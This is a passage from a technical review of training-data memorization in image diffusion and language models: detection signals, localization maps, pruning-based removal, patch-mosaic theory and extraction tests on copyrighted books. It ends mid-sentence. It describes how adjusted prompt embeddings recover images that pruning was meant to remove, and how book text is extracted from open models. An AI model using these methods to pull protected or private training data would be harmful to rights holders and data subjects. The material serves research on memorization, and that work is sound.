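Aᶜ is the head's grid of attention weights with the prompt, written as one long list, and Aᵘ is the same list with the empty prompt. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and the score is 1 minus that cosine. A head that has the same weights in both runs scores 0. If a head splits its attention 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens with the prompt and 0.1 to 0.9 without it, the cosine is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22, and the score is 0.78.

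With memorized captions, a few heads in the first four of the model's 16 cross-attention layers scored much higher than the rest, while scores for other captions were more even. In deeper layers, both kinds of caption produced similar patterns of scores.

Lian and colleagues then tested whether these heads cause copying. In each of the first four layers, they weakened the three heads with the highest scores, the three with the lowest or three at random. Weakening the lowest-scoring heads changed almost nothing. Weakening random heads had a moderate effect, perhaps because the random choice sometimes included high-scoring heads. Weakening the highest-scoring heads had by far the largest effect, and switching them off lowered the average SSCD in v1.4 from 0.512 to 0.158.

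A gentler version removes only the part of each head's output that the prompt adds. It had the same effect on copying and kept the pictures somewhat closer to their prompts. Applying it to layers 5 to 8 instead lowered SSCD only to 0.426. Picture quality was almost unchanged for captions outside the memorized list, so the intervention did not work simply by making the model ignore its prompts.

The same scores can also serve as a detector. Lian and colleagues added up the highest head scores in the first and fourth layers and compared the total with three older signals, using one picture per prompt:

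| Signal | AUROC, v1.4 | Caught at 1% false alarms, v1.4 | AUROC, v2.0 | Caught at 1% false alarms, v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-prediction gap | 0.943 | 34% | 0.914 | 21% |
| Spread of attention over tokens | 0.957 | 43% | 0.848 | 11% |
| Sharpness of the learned distribution | 0.990 | 83% | 0.969 | 50% |
| Attention heads | 0.984 | 78% | 0.962 | 54% |

The head scores do about as well as sharpness, which measures how steeply the model's probabilities fall around a picture. But the head scores miss a fifth of the memorized captions in v1.4 and nearly half in v2.0. False alarms would also outnumber real copies, as with recited tokens. Webster cites an earlier attack that recovered roughly 100 images from 350,000 prompts. At that rate, the v1.4 detector would flag 78 copies and about 3,500 other prompts.

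### Which part of the picture

When a model has memorized a template, a single score can't show which parts of the image it copied. In the carpet picture, it copied the room but not the carpet. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, look for the copied parts by measuring how much each pixel can vary. If the model has memorized the room, the room's pixels can barely change, while the carpet's pixels still can.

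Measuring how much a picture can vary overall does not show whether part of it is copied. Kim and Lee imagine two pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, each of which can vary in 64 independent ways. In the first, the variation affects the whole picture, for instance by changing an object's pose or the lighting. In the second, it affects only a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, and the rest is fixed. Both pictures have the same total variation, but only the second contains a copied region.

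So they measure curvature separately for each coordinate i of the picture:

cᵢ = −∂² log p(x) / ∂xᵢ²

The curvature along a coordinate measures how sharply the log-probability bends when only that coordinate changes. For independent coordinates with normal distributions, it equals one divided by the variance, so a standard deviation of 1 gives a curvature of 1, and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a curvature of 100.

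High curvature can have causes other than copying. If the prompt asks for a black background, the background pixels have no freedom either, even though the model has copied nothing. Kim and Lee therefore subtract the curvature of a model that fits the training data less closely. For this comparison, they tried the same model with an empty prompt and an earlier version of the model with the same prompt. The subtraction should remove the ordinary structure that the two models share and leave the curvature due to memorization.

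They tested the resulting maps against Webster's masks. The table gives intersection over union (the area that map and mask share, divided by the area that either covers) and the share of pixels classified correctly, for templates only:

| Method | Overlap, v1.4 | Pixels correct, v1.4 | Overlap, v2.1 | Pixels correct, v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the whole picture as copied | 0.560 | 56% | 0.649 | 65% |
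| Curvature without subtraction | 0.586 | 60% | 0.649 | 65% |
| Bright Ending, an earlier attention method | 0.751 | 81% | 0.933 | 96% |
| Curvature minus empty-prompt curvature | 0.899 | 94% | 0.943 | 96% |
| Curvature minus earlier model's curvature | 0.921 | 95% | 0.947 | 97% |

The curvature maps are accurate only with the subtraction, and without it they are hardly better than marking the whole picture. Kim and Lee also chose each method's cut-off on the same pictures they used for scoring, which raises all the scores. The v2.1 results are less impressive than they look, because about 85% of the memorized v2 captions begin with the name of one flooring brand, "Shaw Floors", and the pictures have plain floors that are easy to separate from the rest.

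The work also gives a new explanation for the noise-prediction gap. For an ideal model, the squared gap at each coordinate equals the curvature that the prompt adds there, on average over the prompts that fit the picture. Wen and colleagues' detector would then work both because memorized prompts steer strongly and because it subtracts ordinary structure. When Kim and Lee measured the squared gap at the last denoising step and averaged it over four pictures per prompt, it detected 98% of memorized captions in v1.4 with 1% false alarms. Lian and colleagues had reported 34% for the gap, so its accuracy depends heavily on how it is measured and which captions are chosen for comparison.

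### How much noise a stored picture survives

López Amado and colleagues start from the picture instead of the caption. They fix the noise level σ and feed the model's denoised output back into it again and again:

xₖ₊₁ = D_σ(xₖ)

A memorized image tends to stay close to its starting point, while an ordinary one drifts away. The *critical scale* is the highest noise level at which an image stays close for a set number of rounds. One memorized image in Stable Diffusion had a critical scale 6.7 times that of a control.

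In theory, two things raise the critical scale. Suppose a picture makes up a small share θ of the training data, and all the rest lies at distance d from it. For an ideal denoiser, the critical scale is then roughly

d / √(2 log(1/θ))

Doubling the distance doubles the result, but doubling the number of copies raises it by only a few percent. A model can therefore store an unusual picture firmly after very few exposures.

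The researchers tested this on small models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. They added pictures from other collections, between one and 32 times each, and drew 100,000 samples from each model. An added picture appeared among the samples only if the training data held about eight or more copies. The critical scale detected coloured handwritten digits, the most unusual additions, after a single copy. It flagged 88% of the added digits that never appeared among the samples, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of digits outside the training data. For added photographs that resembled the rest of the collection, it flagged only 26% of those never sampled. The flagged pictures that were never sampled had left a measurable trace in the weights, even though ordinary use of the model was very unlikely to reproduce them.

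In Stable Diffusion v1.4, López Amado and colleagues measured how much the caption changes the critical scale at each place in the picture. The average size of this change separated memorized images from controls with an AUROC of 0.997 for verbatim copies and 0.993 for templates, which is no better than the noise-prediction gap. The measure is more useful for matching a picture to its caption, but only in a form that treats the picture as a whole and keeps the sign of the change. In the caption-swap test, this form scored 0.908 for verbatim images and 0.939 for templates.

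The place-by-place version also gives a map, which for one template was bright over a room that the model reproduced every time and dark over a curtain whose pattern varied. López Amado and colleagues judged these maps by eye, without scoring them against masks, so Kim and Lee's method has much better evidence for its accuracy.

### Removing the stored picture

The head results suggest that a developer could remove a memorized picture by disabling a small part of the model. Two methods from 2024 seemed to do this.

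In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons in the cross-attention layers that respond unusually strongly to a memorized caption. They switched off all the candidates, then switched them back on one at a time and kept only those that restored the copying. A verbatim image typically depended on 4 neurons, and a template on 21. For 28 captions, the copying depended on a single neuron. Switching off the chosen neurons lowered the typical SSCD of verbatim images from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 0.80.

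In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) adapted Wanda, a method for shrinking language models that scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the activations that reach it. They zeroed the weights that ranked in the top 1% for memorized captions and also scored higher for those captions than for an empty prompt. The selected weights were largely the same across different groups of memorized captions.

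Both studies tested the captions they already knew. All five researchers behind NeMo then worked with Kowalczuk on *Finding Dori*, which asks whether the pictures are still in the model. Instead of trying other words, they worked on the embedding, the lists of numbers into which the text encoder turns a prompt. They added random noise to the memorized image x, had the pruned model predict the noise, and adjusted the embedding y to reduce the error:

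y ← y − η ∇ ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, y)‖²

Here ε is the noise they added, ε_θ is the model's prediction for the noisy image xₜ at step t, and η sets the size of each adjustment. They repeated this 50 times with new noise and never changed the model's weights. The table gives the memorization rates before and after:

| Images and pruning method | v1.4, original caption | v1.4, adjusted embedding | v2.0, original caption | v2.0, adjusted embedding |
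|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized, NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Memorized, Wanda | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Not memorized, no pruning | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |

After pruning with NeMo, a single adjustment recovered 73% of the images in v1.4. The pruning had broken the link between captions and images but left the images in the model.

### Why the control matters

This conclusion depends on the last row of the table, because a long enough search can make the model produce any picture. When Kowalczuk and colleagues allowed 1,000 adjustments to the embedding, they reproduced all 100 photographs they tried from a collection that the model had not memorized. The embedding contains 59,136 numbers, while Stable Diffusion represents a picture internally with only 16,384. After a search that long, the embedding itself can carry the information, much as a pasted text does in input copying,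 and the output no longer shows what the weights contain.

The evidence of memorization is therefore how few adjustments an image needs. Memorized images usually needed about ten, and non-memorized photographs about 500. With the limit of 50 adjustments, non-memorized images became more similar to their targets, with an average SSCD of 0.48 instead of 0.17, but almost none passed 0.7 (the rate is 0.00 in the main results and 0.02 in the accompanying text). The researchers also tried to rule out false copies by keeping the embeddings within the range that real prompts produce, but this only slowed the search. Non-memorized photographs still appeared after 2,000 adjustments.

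The limit of 50 comes from experiments on this model and might not suit another. Pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated from ordinary captions took about 200 adjustments, so the margin is smaller for pictures the model already produces easily. The method also needs the original image as its target, so it can test whether a model has stored a suspected picture but cannot discover unknown ones.

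Kowalczuk and colleagues then argued that the model does not store an image in any one place. They searched for embeddings that produce one memorized image, starting from 100 random embeddings. Every search succeeded, and the resulting embeddings were far apart. The model's activations differed about as much between these embeddings as between captions for different memorized images. NeMo and Wanda also identified different weights for different embeddings. In most layers, the weights Wanda identified for embeddings of the same image had an overlap below 0.6, no more than for different images. This fits Chavhan and colleagues' finding that many memorized captions share the same weights, and suggests that those weights respond to memorized prompts in general.

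Removing the pictures took changes throughout the model. The researchers retrained all the weights so that the adjusted embeddings produced similar but different pictures, which lowered the memorization rate under attack to 0.02 without harming image quality. Retraining only a small set of added weights failed. This is good evidence against storage at the sites that NeMo and Wanda chose, but weaker evidence that no local store exists, because the analysis of activations and weights concentrated on the layers where those methods work.

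### Whether the head result still stands

Lian and colleagues' experiments support the claim that a few attention heads help a known caption start the copying. Their title goes further and places memorization in those heads, which seems to contradict *Finding Dori*, but the experiments are compatible with the picture itself being stored across the rest of the network. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already suggested such a division in 2024, when they wrote that the neurons they identified trigger a copy that other parts of the model carry out. Results on text are similar. Lasy and colleagues found a small circuit that starts a recitation and suggested that the stored words are more widely distributed.

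On average, the heads that Lian and colleagues selected include 61% of the neurons NeMo finds for a caption, or 77% counting only the first four layers. Since those neurons failed to contain the pictures, one would expect adjusted embeddings to get around the heads too, but Lian and colleagues did not test this. Their method might hold up better than NeMo because it chooses the heads again for every new prompt, while NeMo switches off a fixed set of neurons. But even if it blocked every embedding, the picture could still be in the weights.

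López Amado and colleagues have evidence that Stable Diffusion can reproduce parts of some memorized images without a caption. They hid a quarter of each image and had the model fill it in with an empty prompt, and for some images it restored the missing part closely. Part of the match could come from guessing, since most of the image was visible, but the images the model restored best also tended to have a high critical scale without a caption. The attention heads that pass on the caption therefore cannot be the only place where such images are stored.

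### Old captions and newer models

Nearly all these results come from about 500 captions for Stable Diffusion v1 (2022) and a smaller set for v2. Measurements can disagree even on the same captions. Before any intervention, the typical SSCD for templates in v1.4 is 0.04 in Hintersdorf and colleagues' tests, 0.18 in Kowalczuk and colleagues' and 0.43 in Lian and colleagues'. The three groups may have compared the outputs with different training images, since a template by definition has many near-matches. A reported drop in template copying therefore means little without the starting value and the choice of comparison image.

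Few tests have been run on newer models. Zhao and colleagues tried their method on Stable Diffusion 3 and reported that it reduced copying more than the alternatives they could adapt. Lian and colleagues ran the 500 old captions through the same model, which replaces the earlier network with a transformer. Only 32 captions gave an SSCD above 0.30, and the usual threshold for a copy is 0.7. Suppressing the heads lowered the average for those 32 from 0.34 to 0.22. Since most of these pictures were not copies in the first place, the result is weak evidence about whether the same heads drive copying in the newer design.

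It also doesn't show that Stable Diffusion 3 has memorized less. Webster's search found the captions that made an older model copy, and a model trained on different data may have memorized different pictures. Finding those would require a new search that starts from the newer model's training captions.

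## Images and text assembled from training fragments

A template copy, such as the room with a new carpet, contains most of one training image. Recombination draws smaller pieces from many images, which makes its results the hardest to classify as either copying or generation. The theory of recombination is also unusually exact, because for some small image models an equation can predict which picture the model will make from given noise.

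### Why perfect training would produce only copies

For a finite training set, the best possible guess at the clean picture behind a noisy one has an exact formula. Suppose the noisy picture is z = a·x + σ·noise, where x is the clean picture, σ is the noise level and a² + σ² = 1. If the training pictures are x₁ to x_N, the guess with the lowest average squared error is a weighted average of them:

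D(z) = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N

wᵢ = exp(−‖z − a·xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − a·xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The weight wᵢ is the probability that z started out as training picture i, so pictures close to z count for more. The guess also determines the *score*, the direction in which z becomes more probable fastest:

s(z) = (a·D(z) − z) / σ²

At each denoising step, the model follows the score.

The smallest example has two one-dimensional "pictures", the numbers −1 and 1. The score is then (a·tanh(az/σ²) − z) / σ². The table shows the weights when z is 0.2, slightly nearer to 1:

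| Noise level σ | Weight of 1 | Weight of −1 | Best guess D(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | below 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.00 |

In a real run z also moves, which speeds this up. As z gets closer to 1, the weight of 1 increases, and so does the pull towards it. Every run that starts above zero ends at 1 and every run that starts below zero ends at −1, so the model never produces 0.5.

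The same happens with photographs, so a model that minimized its loss perfectly could only return its training set. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that any originality must come from a model's failure to reach this optimum. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, added a little noise to photographs from outside the training set. The optimal formula replaced each photograph with the nearest training image, while a trained network returned something close to the original.

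### The patch-mosaic theory

In a paper first posted in December 2024, Kamb and Ganguli asked how a network can miss its target and still make sensible pictures. They studied convolutional networks, which have two built-in limits. The first is *locality*, which means that at each step, the change to a pixel depends only on a small window around it. The second is *equivariance*, which means that the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

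They then worked out the best score a model could learn under each limit. With equivariance alone, the model could produce only training images and shifted copies of them. With locality alone, different parts of the picture can move towards different training images, because distant pixels no longer share one set of weights. But each part has to match something at the same position in a training image. With both limits, a patch can move towards any training patch from any position. This is the equivariant local score, given here for one pixel p:

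s(z)[p] = (1/σ²) · Σ_q w_q(p) · (a·q₀ − z[p])

w_q(p) = exp(−‖z_p − a·q‖² / 2σ²) / Σ_r exp(−‖z_p − a·r‖² / 2σ²)

q and r each range over every patch of every training image, q₀ is the central pixel of q, and z_p is the patch of the noisy picture around p. The formula has the same form as the optimal one, with patches in place of whole pictures. The same feedback operates separately in each neighbourhood, so each neighbourhood settles on its own source. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. They prove that if the process converges, each pixel ends up with exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings.

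Their simplest example uses two training images, one all black and one all white, and windows of 3 × 3 pixels. A finished picture can be any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. Vertical stripes two or more pixels wide meet this condition. On a canvas 32 pixels wide that wraps around at the edges, such stripes alone allow at least 2¹⁶ (65,536) pictures.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two pictures pixel by pixel using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. The table gives the median r² over 100 pictures for the best-predicted network on each dataset and for one network with attention layers. The last column shows how well the memorizing formula predicted the same pictures.

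| Dataset and network | Patch mosaic | Memorizing formula |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, network with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The theory does not predict the size of the patches, so Kamb and Ganguli measured it in the trained networks. It shrank from a large part of the picture at the start of generation to 3 × 3 pixels at the end. The networks trained on clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs, and the formula generated the same trousers. This familiar fault occurs because the patches are small late in generation, so pixels on one side of the picture are set without information about the legs on the other.

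Attention lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly, which breaks the assumption of locality. In the largest group of pictures from the network with attention, attention seemed to cut a recognizable object out of the mosaic and smooth the background. Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, extended the theory to a convolutional network with one final attention layer. They argued that attention makes the arrangement of local features consistent across the whole picture, and confirmed this on a dataset built for the purpose.

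Large models may still work more locally than their design requires. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion's pictures stayed coherent when every self-attention layer was limited to windows of 13 × 13 positions. This result is only indirect support for a mosaic of training fragments, though, because each position is in a compressed version of the picture and covers many pixels.

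### Where the locality comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the network's architecture, while Lukoianov and colleagues attribute it to the training data. In ordinary photographs, nearby pixels have similar colours and distant ones are only weakly related, so any good denoiser should learn to estimate each pixel from those around it.

They calculated which pixels a denoiser should look at using the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that only multiplies and adds pixel values. It splits a picture into the patterns along which the training images vary most, called principal components, and keeps a fraction of each:

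fraction kept = λ² / (λ² + σ²)

λ² is the variance of the training images along that pattern. If the noise variance σ² is 1, the filter keeps 80% of a pattern with variance 4 and 20% of a pattern with variance 0.25.

Several results support the explanation from data. A convolutional network and a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 relied on similar neighbourhoods, as did the Wiener filter, even though the transformer has no built-in locality. On centred faces, a network's output near one eye also depended on the other eye. In the most direct test, Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint "W" in a random colour to every training image. The output of a convolutional network trained on these images depended on pixels in the shape of a W, which is not a local neighbourhood.

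Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither data statistics nor the size of the window each pixel draws on is enough to explain what a model generates. They trained variants of one convolutional network on the same 1,000 faces and started them from the same noise. The variants differed in their number of pooling layers, which shrink the picture inside the network and so widen each pixel's window. The network mostly copied training faces with four pooling layers, made new faces with three, and made distorted ones with two. Data statistics alone cannot explain this difference because the data never changed. Window size cannot explain everything either, because reducing the number of channels blurred the faces without changing the window.

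These findings conflict less than the papers' framing suggests. A set of 1,000 faces is small enough for a network to memorize, so the network's capacity determines whether it copies. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the networks Lukoianov and colleagues compared on it had to rely on regularities in the data. Which regularities a network learns can depend on the data even if the architecture determines how much it can store.

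Pham trained models on increasingly large datasets to follow the change from copying to generalizing. Between the two stages, a small share of outputs were *spurious*, meaning that the model generated them repeatedly even though they were far from every training image. Some spurious patterns are combinations of stored ones. The model's learned distribution curved sharply around spurious images, much as it does around memorized ones, so a detector based on curvature could wrongly flag a new image as a copy.

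### What a good prediction shows about the network

A close match between Kamb and Ganguli's formula and a network does not show that the network stores patches. The Wiener filter stores no patches and uses only the average image and the covariances between pixels, but it predicted a network's pictures better than the formula did in Lukoianov and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with an r² of 0.41 against 0.30. Their own model, which compares pictures only at the pixels the Wiener filter relies on, reached 0.59.

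*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) rebuilt these models in a common framework and tested them on a different network. The Wiener filter scored 0.72, Lukoianov and colleagues' model 0.69 and Kamb and Ganguli's 0.66. But the best patch models had a lower average squared error than the Wiener filter. A version with adjustable patches and extra synthetic images scored 0.76, compared with 0.93 for a second trained network.

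Kamb and Ganguli's formula has scored r² values of 0.95, 0.66 and 0.30 on the same dataset. The networks differed, and the groups may also have calculated r² differently, because the memorizing formula scored 0.42 in Kamb and Ganguli's tests but below zero in the other two, and a squared correlation cannot be negative. The high figures are good evidence about the small convolutional networks that Kamb and Ganguli trained, but weaker evidence about diffusion models in general.

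Other accounts don't involve patches. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes networks as breaking each picture into wave-like patterns that follow its contours, then shrinking the parts that are mostly noise. That would make the network more like an adaptive filter than a collection of fragments, although the paper doesn't formally define these patterns.

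### From pixels to tokens

Some diffusion models work with tokens instead of continuous pixel values, including models that generate text. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, derived a mosaic formula for the kind that adds noise by replacing tokens with random ones. Each training patch gets a weight of

e^(−βd), where β = log(1 + αK / (1 − α))

Here d is the number of positions where the training patch and the noisy patch differ, K is the number of possible tokens, and α is the probability that a token is unchanged by the noise. With two possible tokens and α = 0.5, e^β is 3, so each mismatch divides a patch's weight by 3. At α = 0.9, each mismatch divides it by 19, and the closest patch soon dominates.

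Bechara and colleagues tested the formula on images with few possible pixel values, not on text. With eight values on CIFAR-10, the network and the formula agreed on the most likely value 92% of the time for 3 × 3 windows, but only 82% for 7 × 7 windows. Larger windows have so many possible contents that the training set covers few of them, and the network generalizes to the rest in ways the formula does not capture.

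Masked diffusion, which hides tokens instead of changing them, fits less well. The exact formula uses only training patches that match every visible token, so it has no output when none match, whereas real networks still produce one. Bechara and colleagues could imitate the networks only by allowing near-matches, to a degree they fitted to each network.

It is unclear how far this applies to prose. A sentence often depends on words far outside a small window, and ordinary language models use attention to reach them. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models mostly failed to reassemble a text from separate 25-token pieces, so text fragments do not join as easily as image patches.

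### Whether a mosaic is only a copy

The patch-mosaic theory invites the objection that such a model only copies. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The network makes its pictures in the way the theory describes.
2. In such a picture, every piece comes from a training image.
3. Anything made entirely of copied pieces is itself a copy.

The theory describes the outputs of small convolutional networks well, but the objection depends on it also describing how the networks work internally. The formula uses every training patch at every step. Kamb and Ganguli's smaller network has about 3.5 million weights, by a rough count from its layers, while the CIFAR-10 training images contain about 154 million numbers. The network therefore cannot store all the patches exactly and must use a more compact summary. That summary might preserve some patches and blur others, and comparing outputs cannot show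 which.

The theorem guarantees that each pixel's colour comes from a training image, but it doesn't guarantee this for larger pieces. The patch around the pixel has to be closer to its source than to any other training patch, but it need not be identical. In the black-and-white example, every 3 × 3 patch in the training set has a single colour, so a striped picture's patches of six black pixels and three white ones appear nowhere in the training data.

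If the pieces are single pixels, the rule holds, but a photograph taken tomorrow would also consist entirely of "copied" pixels, because nearly every colour occurs somewhere in a large training set. If the piece is the whole picture, only duplicates count as copies, so the room with the new carpet does not. For pieces between these sizes, a match means more the more surprising it is. With eight values per pixel, there are about 134 million possible 3 × 3 patches, and CIFAR-10 contains about 51 million patches of that size, one for each pixel, so matches are to be expected. There are about 10⁴⁴ possible 7 × 7 patches, so a match at that size would mean much more, unless the patch shows something as common as clear sky.

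Almost every sentence consists of words that other people have used, yet most sentences are new, so a text made of copied pieces is not necessarily a copy. Defenders of image models can make the same argument about images assembled from copied patches. The comparison is fair for small patches but gets worse as they grow. A patch that holds an entire painted eye is less like a word than like a quoted line, which someone composed and a reader might recognize.

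The comparison is also weak because a writer chooses words to fit a thought about the whole sentence, whereas each neighbourhood in a mosaic settles using only what is near it, and agreement between distant parts has to build up over many steps. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, measured how much one pixel's value reveals about another's during denoising. In simple models, this shared information spread outwards roughly as Brownian motion would predict. The mosaic's arrangement is new in the same sense as the three-legged trousers, so novelty alone is a weak reason to call the process creative.

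Probably no one could recognize a particular source for most of the small patches in the result. Niedoba and colleagues point to a finding that networks trained on two halves of a dataset, with no image in common, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise. Neither half was necessary to produce these pictures, so no single image in it was either. The pictures therefore count as generated under the test of removing an example and retraining.

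But that test fails on common patches, as it did on the many copies of the Gettysburg Address, because a model may reproduce a stretch of brick wall very closely without depending on any one photograph. The failure matters less here, since nobody could say whose wall it was. Tracing a patch to its source becomes worthwhile when the patch is both large and rare. Half of a photographer's signature, for example, points to one person's work even if everything around it is new, whereas a blue corner of sky could come from thousands of photographs.

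## Extraction as evidence of memorization

Someone who suspects a particular source can test for memorization by prompting the model and comparing its output with the original. Most published evidence of memorization in language models comes from tests like this, which don't require looking inside the model. The hard part is showing that matching text came from the weights, since a model can also copy it from the prompt or guess it.

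### Exact, probable and near matches

In the standard test, called discoverable extraction, a researcher takes 100 tokens from a training document and gives the model the first 50, the prefix. The model continues with greedy decoding, and the extraction succeeds if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens, about 37 English words, as the field's minimum, because a shorter match can easily be a coincidence.

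Testing for extraction with greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, and it can miss text that the model often produces when sampled. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B assigned a probability of 14.3% to the exact continuation of a passage and 14.8% to a slightly different one. Greedy decoding produced the altered version, so the test recorded a failure to extract the passage. A user who sampled from the model would still get Fitzgerald's exact words about once in seven attempts.

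*Probabilistic extraction* measures that probability instead of checking a single output. It multiplies the probabilities of the 50 real tokens, so if each one has a probability of 0.9, the whole continuation has a probability of

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

Running the model once over the complete passage gives the probability of every token in it, so the researcher doesn't have to generate any text. Most of these studies assume top-40 sampling, which allows only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. A passage then has a probability of zero if any of its tokens is outside the top 40.

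The probability also shows how many attempts an extraction would take. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.5%, it takes about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once.

*Near-verbatim extraction* also counts continuations that differ from the original by a few tokens, usually up to five insertions, deletions or substitutions. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact text and two close variants have a combined probability of 35.8%. There are too many variants to add up them all, since changing at most two tokens in a 50-token passage already gives more than a trillion possibilities. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps a small number of the most probable partial continuations at each step, and add up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close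 enough to the original. The total is a lower bound, because any variant the search misses could only increase it. Counting near-verbatim matches this way raised the share of Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce with a probability of at least 0.1% from 1.42% to 2.57%. A few passages had an exact-match probability of zero but a near-match probability above 85%.

Extraction rates also depend on how the model generates text, not only on the model itself. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that start from hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps. These models were more likely to reproduce training text exactly when they used more steps and so filled in fewer tokens at a time.

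### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Developers usually report an average extraction rate over random training passages, which is little help in judging how much of a particular work can be extracted. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured extraction for individual books instead. It tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several companies used for training.

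They moved through each book ten characters at a time, testing a new 50-token continuation at every stop. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 overlapping tests. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one continuation above a chosen probability. The table gives coverage for two books at three cut-offs:

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
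|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

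All three models were trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of only about 0.6% across random passages from Books3, but it had memorized *1984* and *Harry Potter* almost completely. Most of the models memorized little or nothing of most of the books.

Models of similar size also differed on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist*, counting continuations with a probability of at least 0.1%, was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Within the Llama family, newer versions generally memorized more than older ones of the same size. So neither the size of a model nor the presence of a book in its training data is enough to predict how much of the book it memorized.

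To check that these were real extractions, the researchers ran the same procedure in cases where memorization should have been impossible. They tested Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It reproduced only a few famous quotations that appear in the book, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. They also tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. For the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no continuation had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵ except the copyright notice and popular quotations. The 0.1% cut-off for extraction was therefore very conservative.

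### What production models have produced

Researchers have also recovered training text from commercial models. Carlini (2025) reports in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that he and his colleagues found a much higher rate of memorization in ChatGPT than in earlier models, but that almost everything they recovered was boilerplate that appears all over the internet. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 study that recovered substantial portions of in-copyright books nearly word for word from production models.

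Published extraction totals are minimums for how much a model memorized. In 2020, a team including Carlini extracted about 600 training examples from GPT-2. Carlini explains that the team checked only 1,800 candidates, because they had to search for each one by hand, and a third of those were memorized. The team wanted to show that a privacy leak was possible and had little reason to keep counting. Some people have since mistakenly cited 600 as the total that GPT-2 memorized.

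Studies can also overcount. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that versions of three leading models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper accepts its longest matches, of up to about 460 consecutive words, as genuine extraction, but rejects the percentages because they include every run of five matching words, pooled from outputs that together are about 100 times as long as the book. If a five-word phrase occurs six times in the book, a single match counts as covering all six places. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was 20–51%, although no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row.

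The prompts in that study also described each passage in detail, so the models could have assembled some of the matches from the prompt. In an example Cooper invented, the prompt mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A model that writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" matches eight words of the imaginary book, but every important word came from the prompt. The study removed matches that shared five consecutive words with the prompt, which would not catch this one. It also didn't run the same procedure on books published after the models' training, so it doesn't show how much coverage to expect without memorization.

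### The matched comparison

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* makes that missing check the centre of the method. Cooper and colleagues argue that a high probability means nothing until one knows how high it would be for similar text that the model never saw. Their test works as follows:

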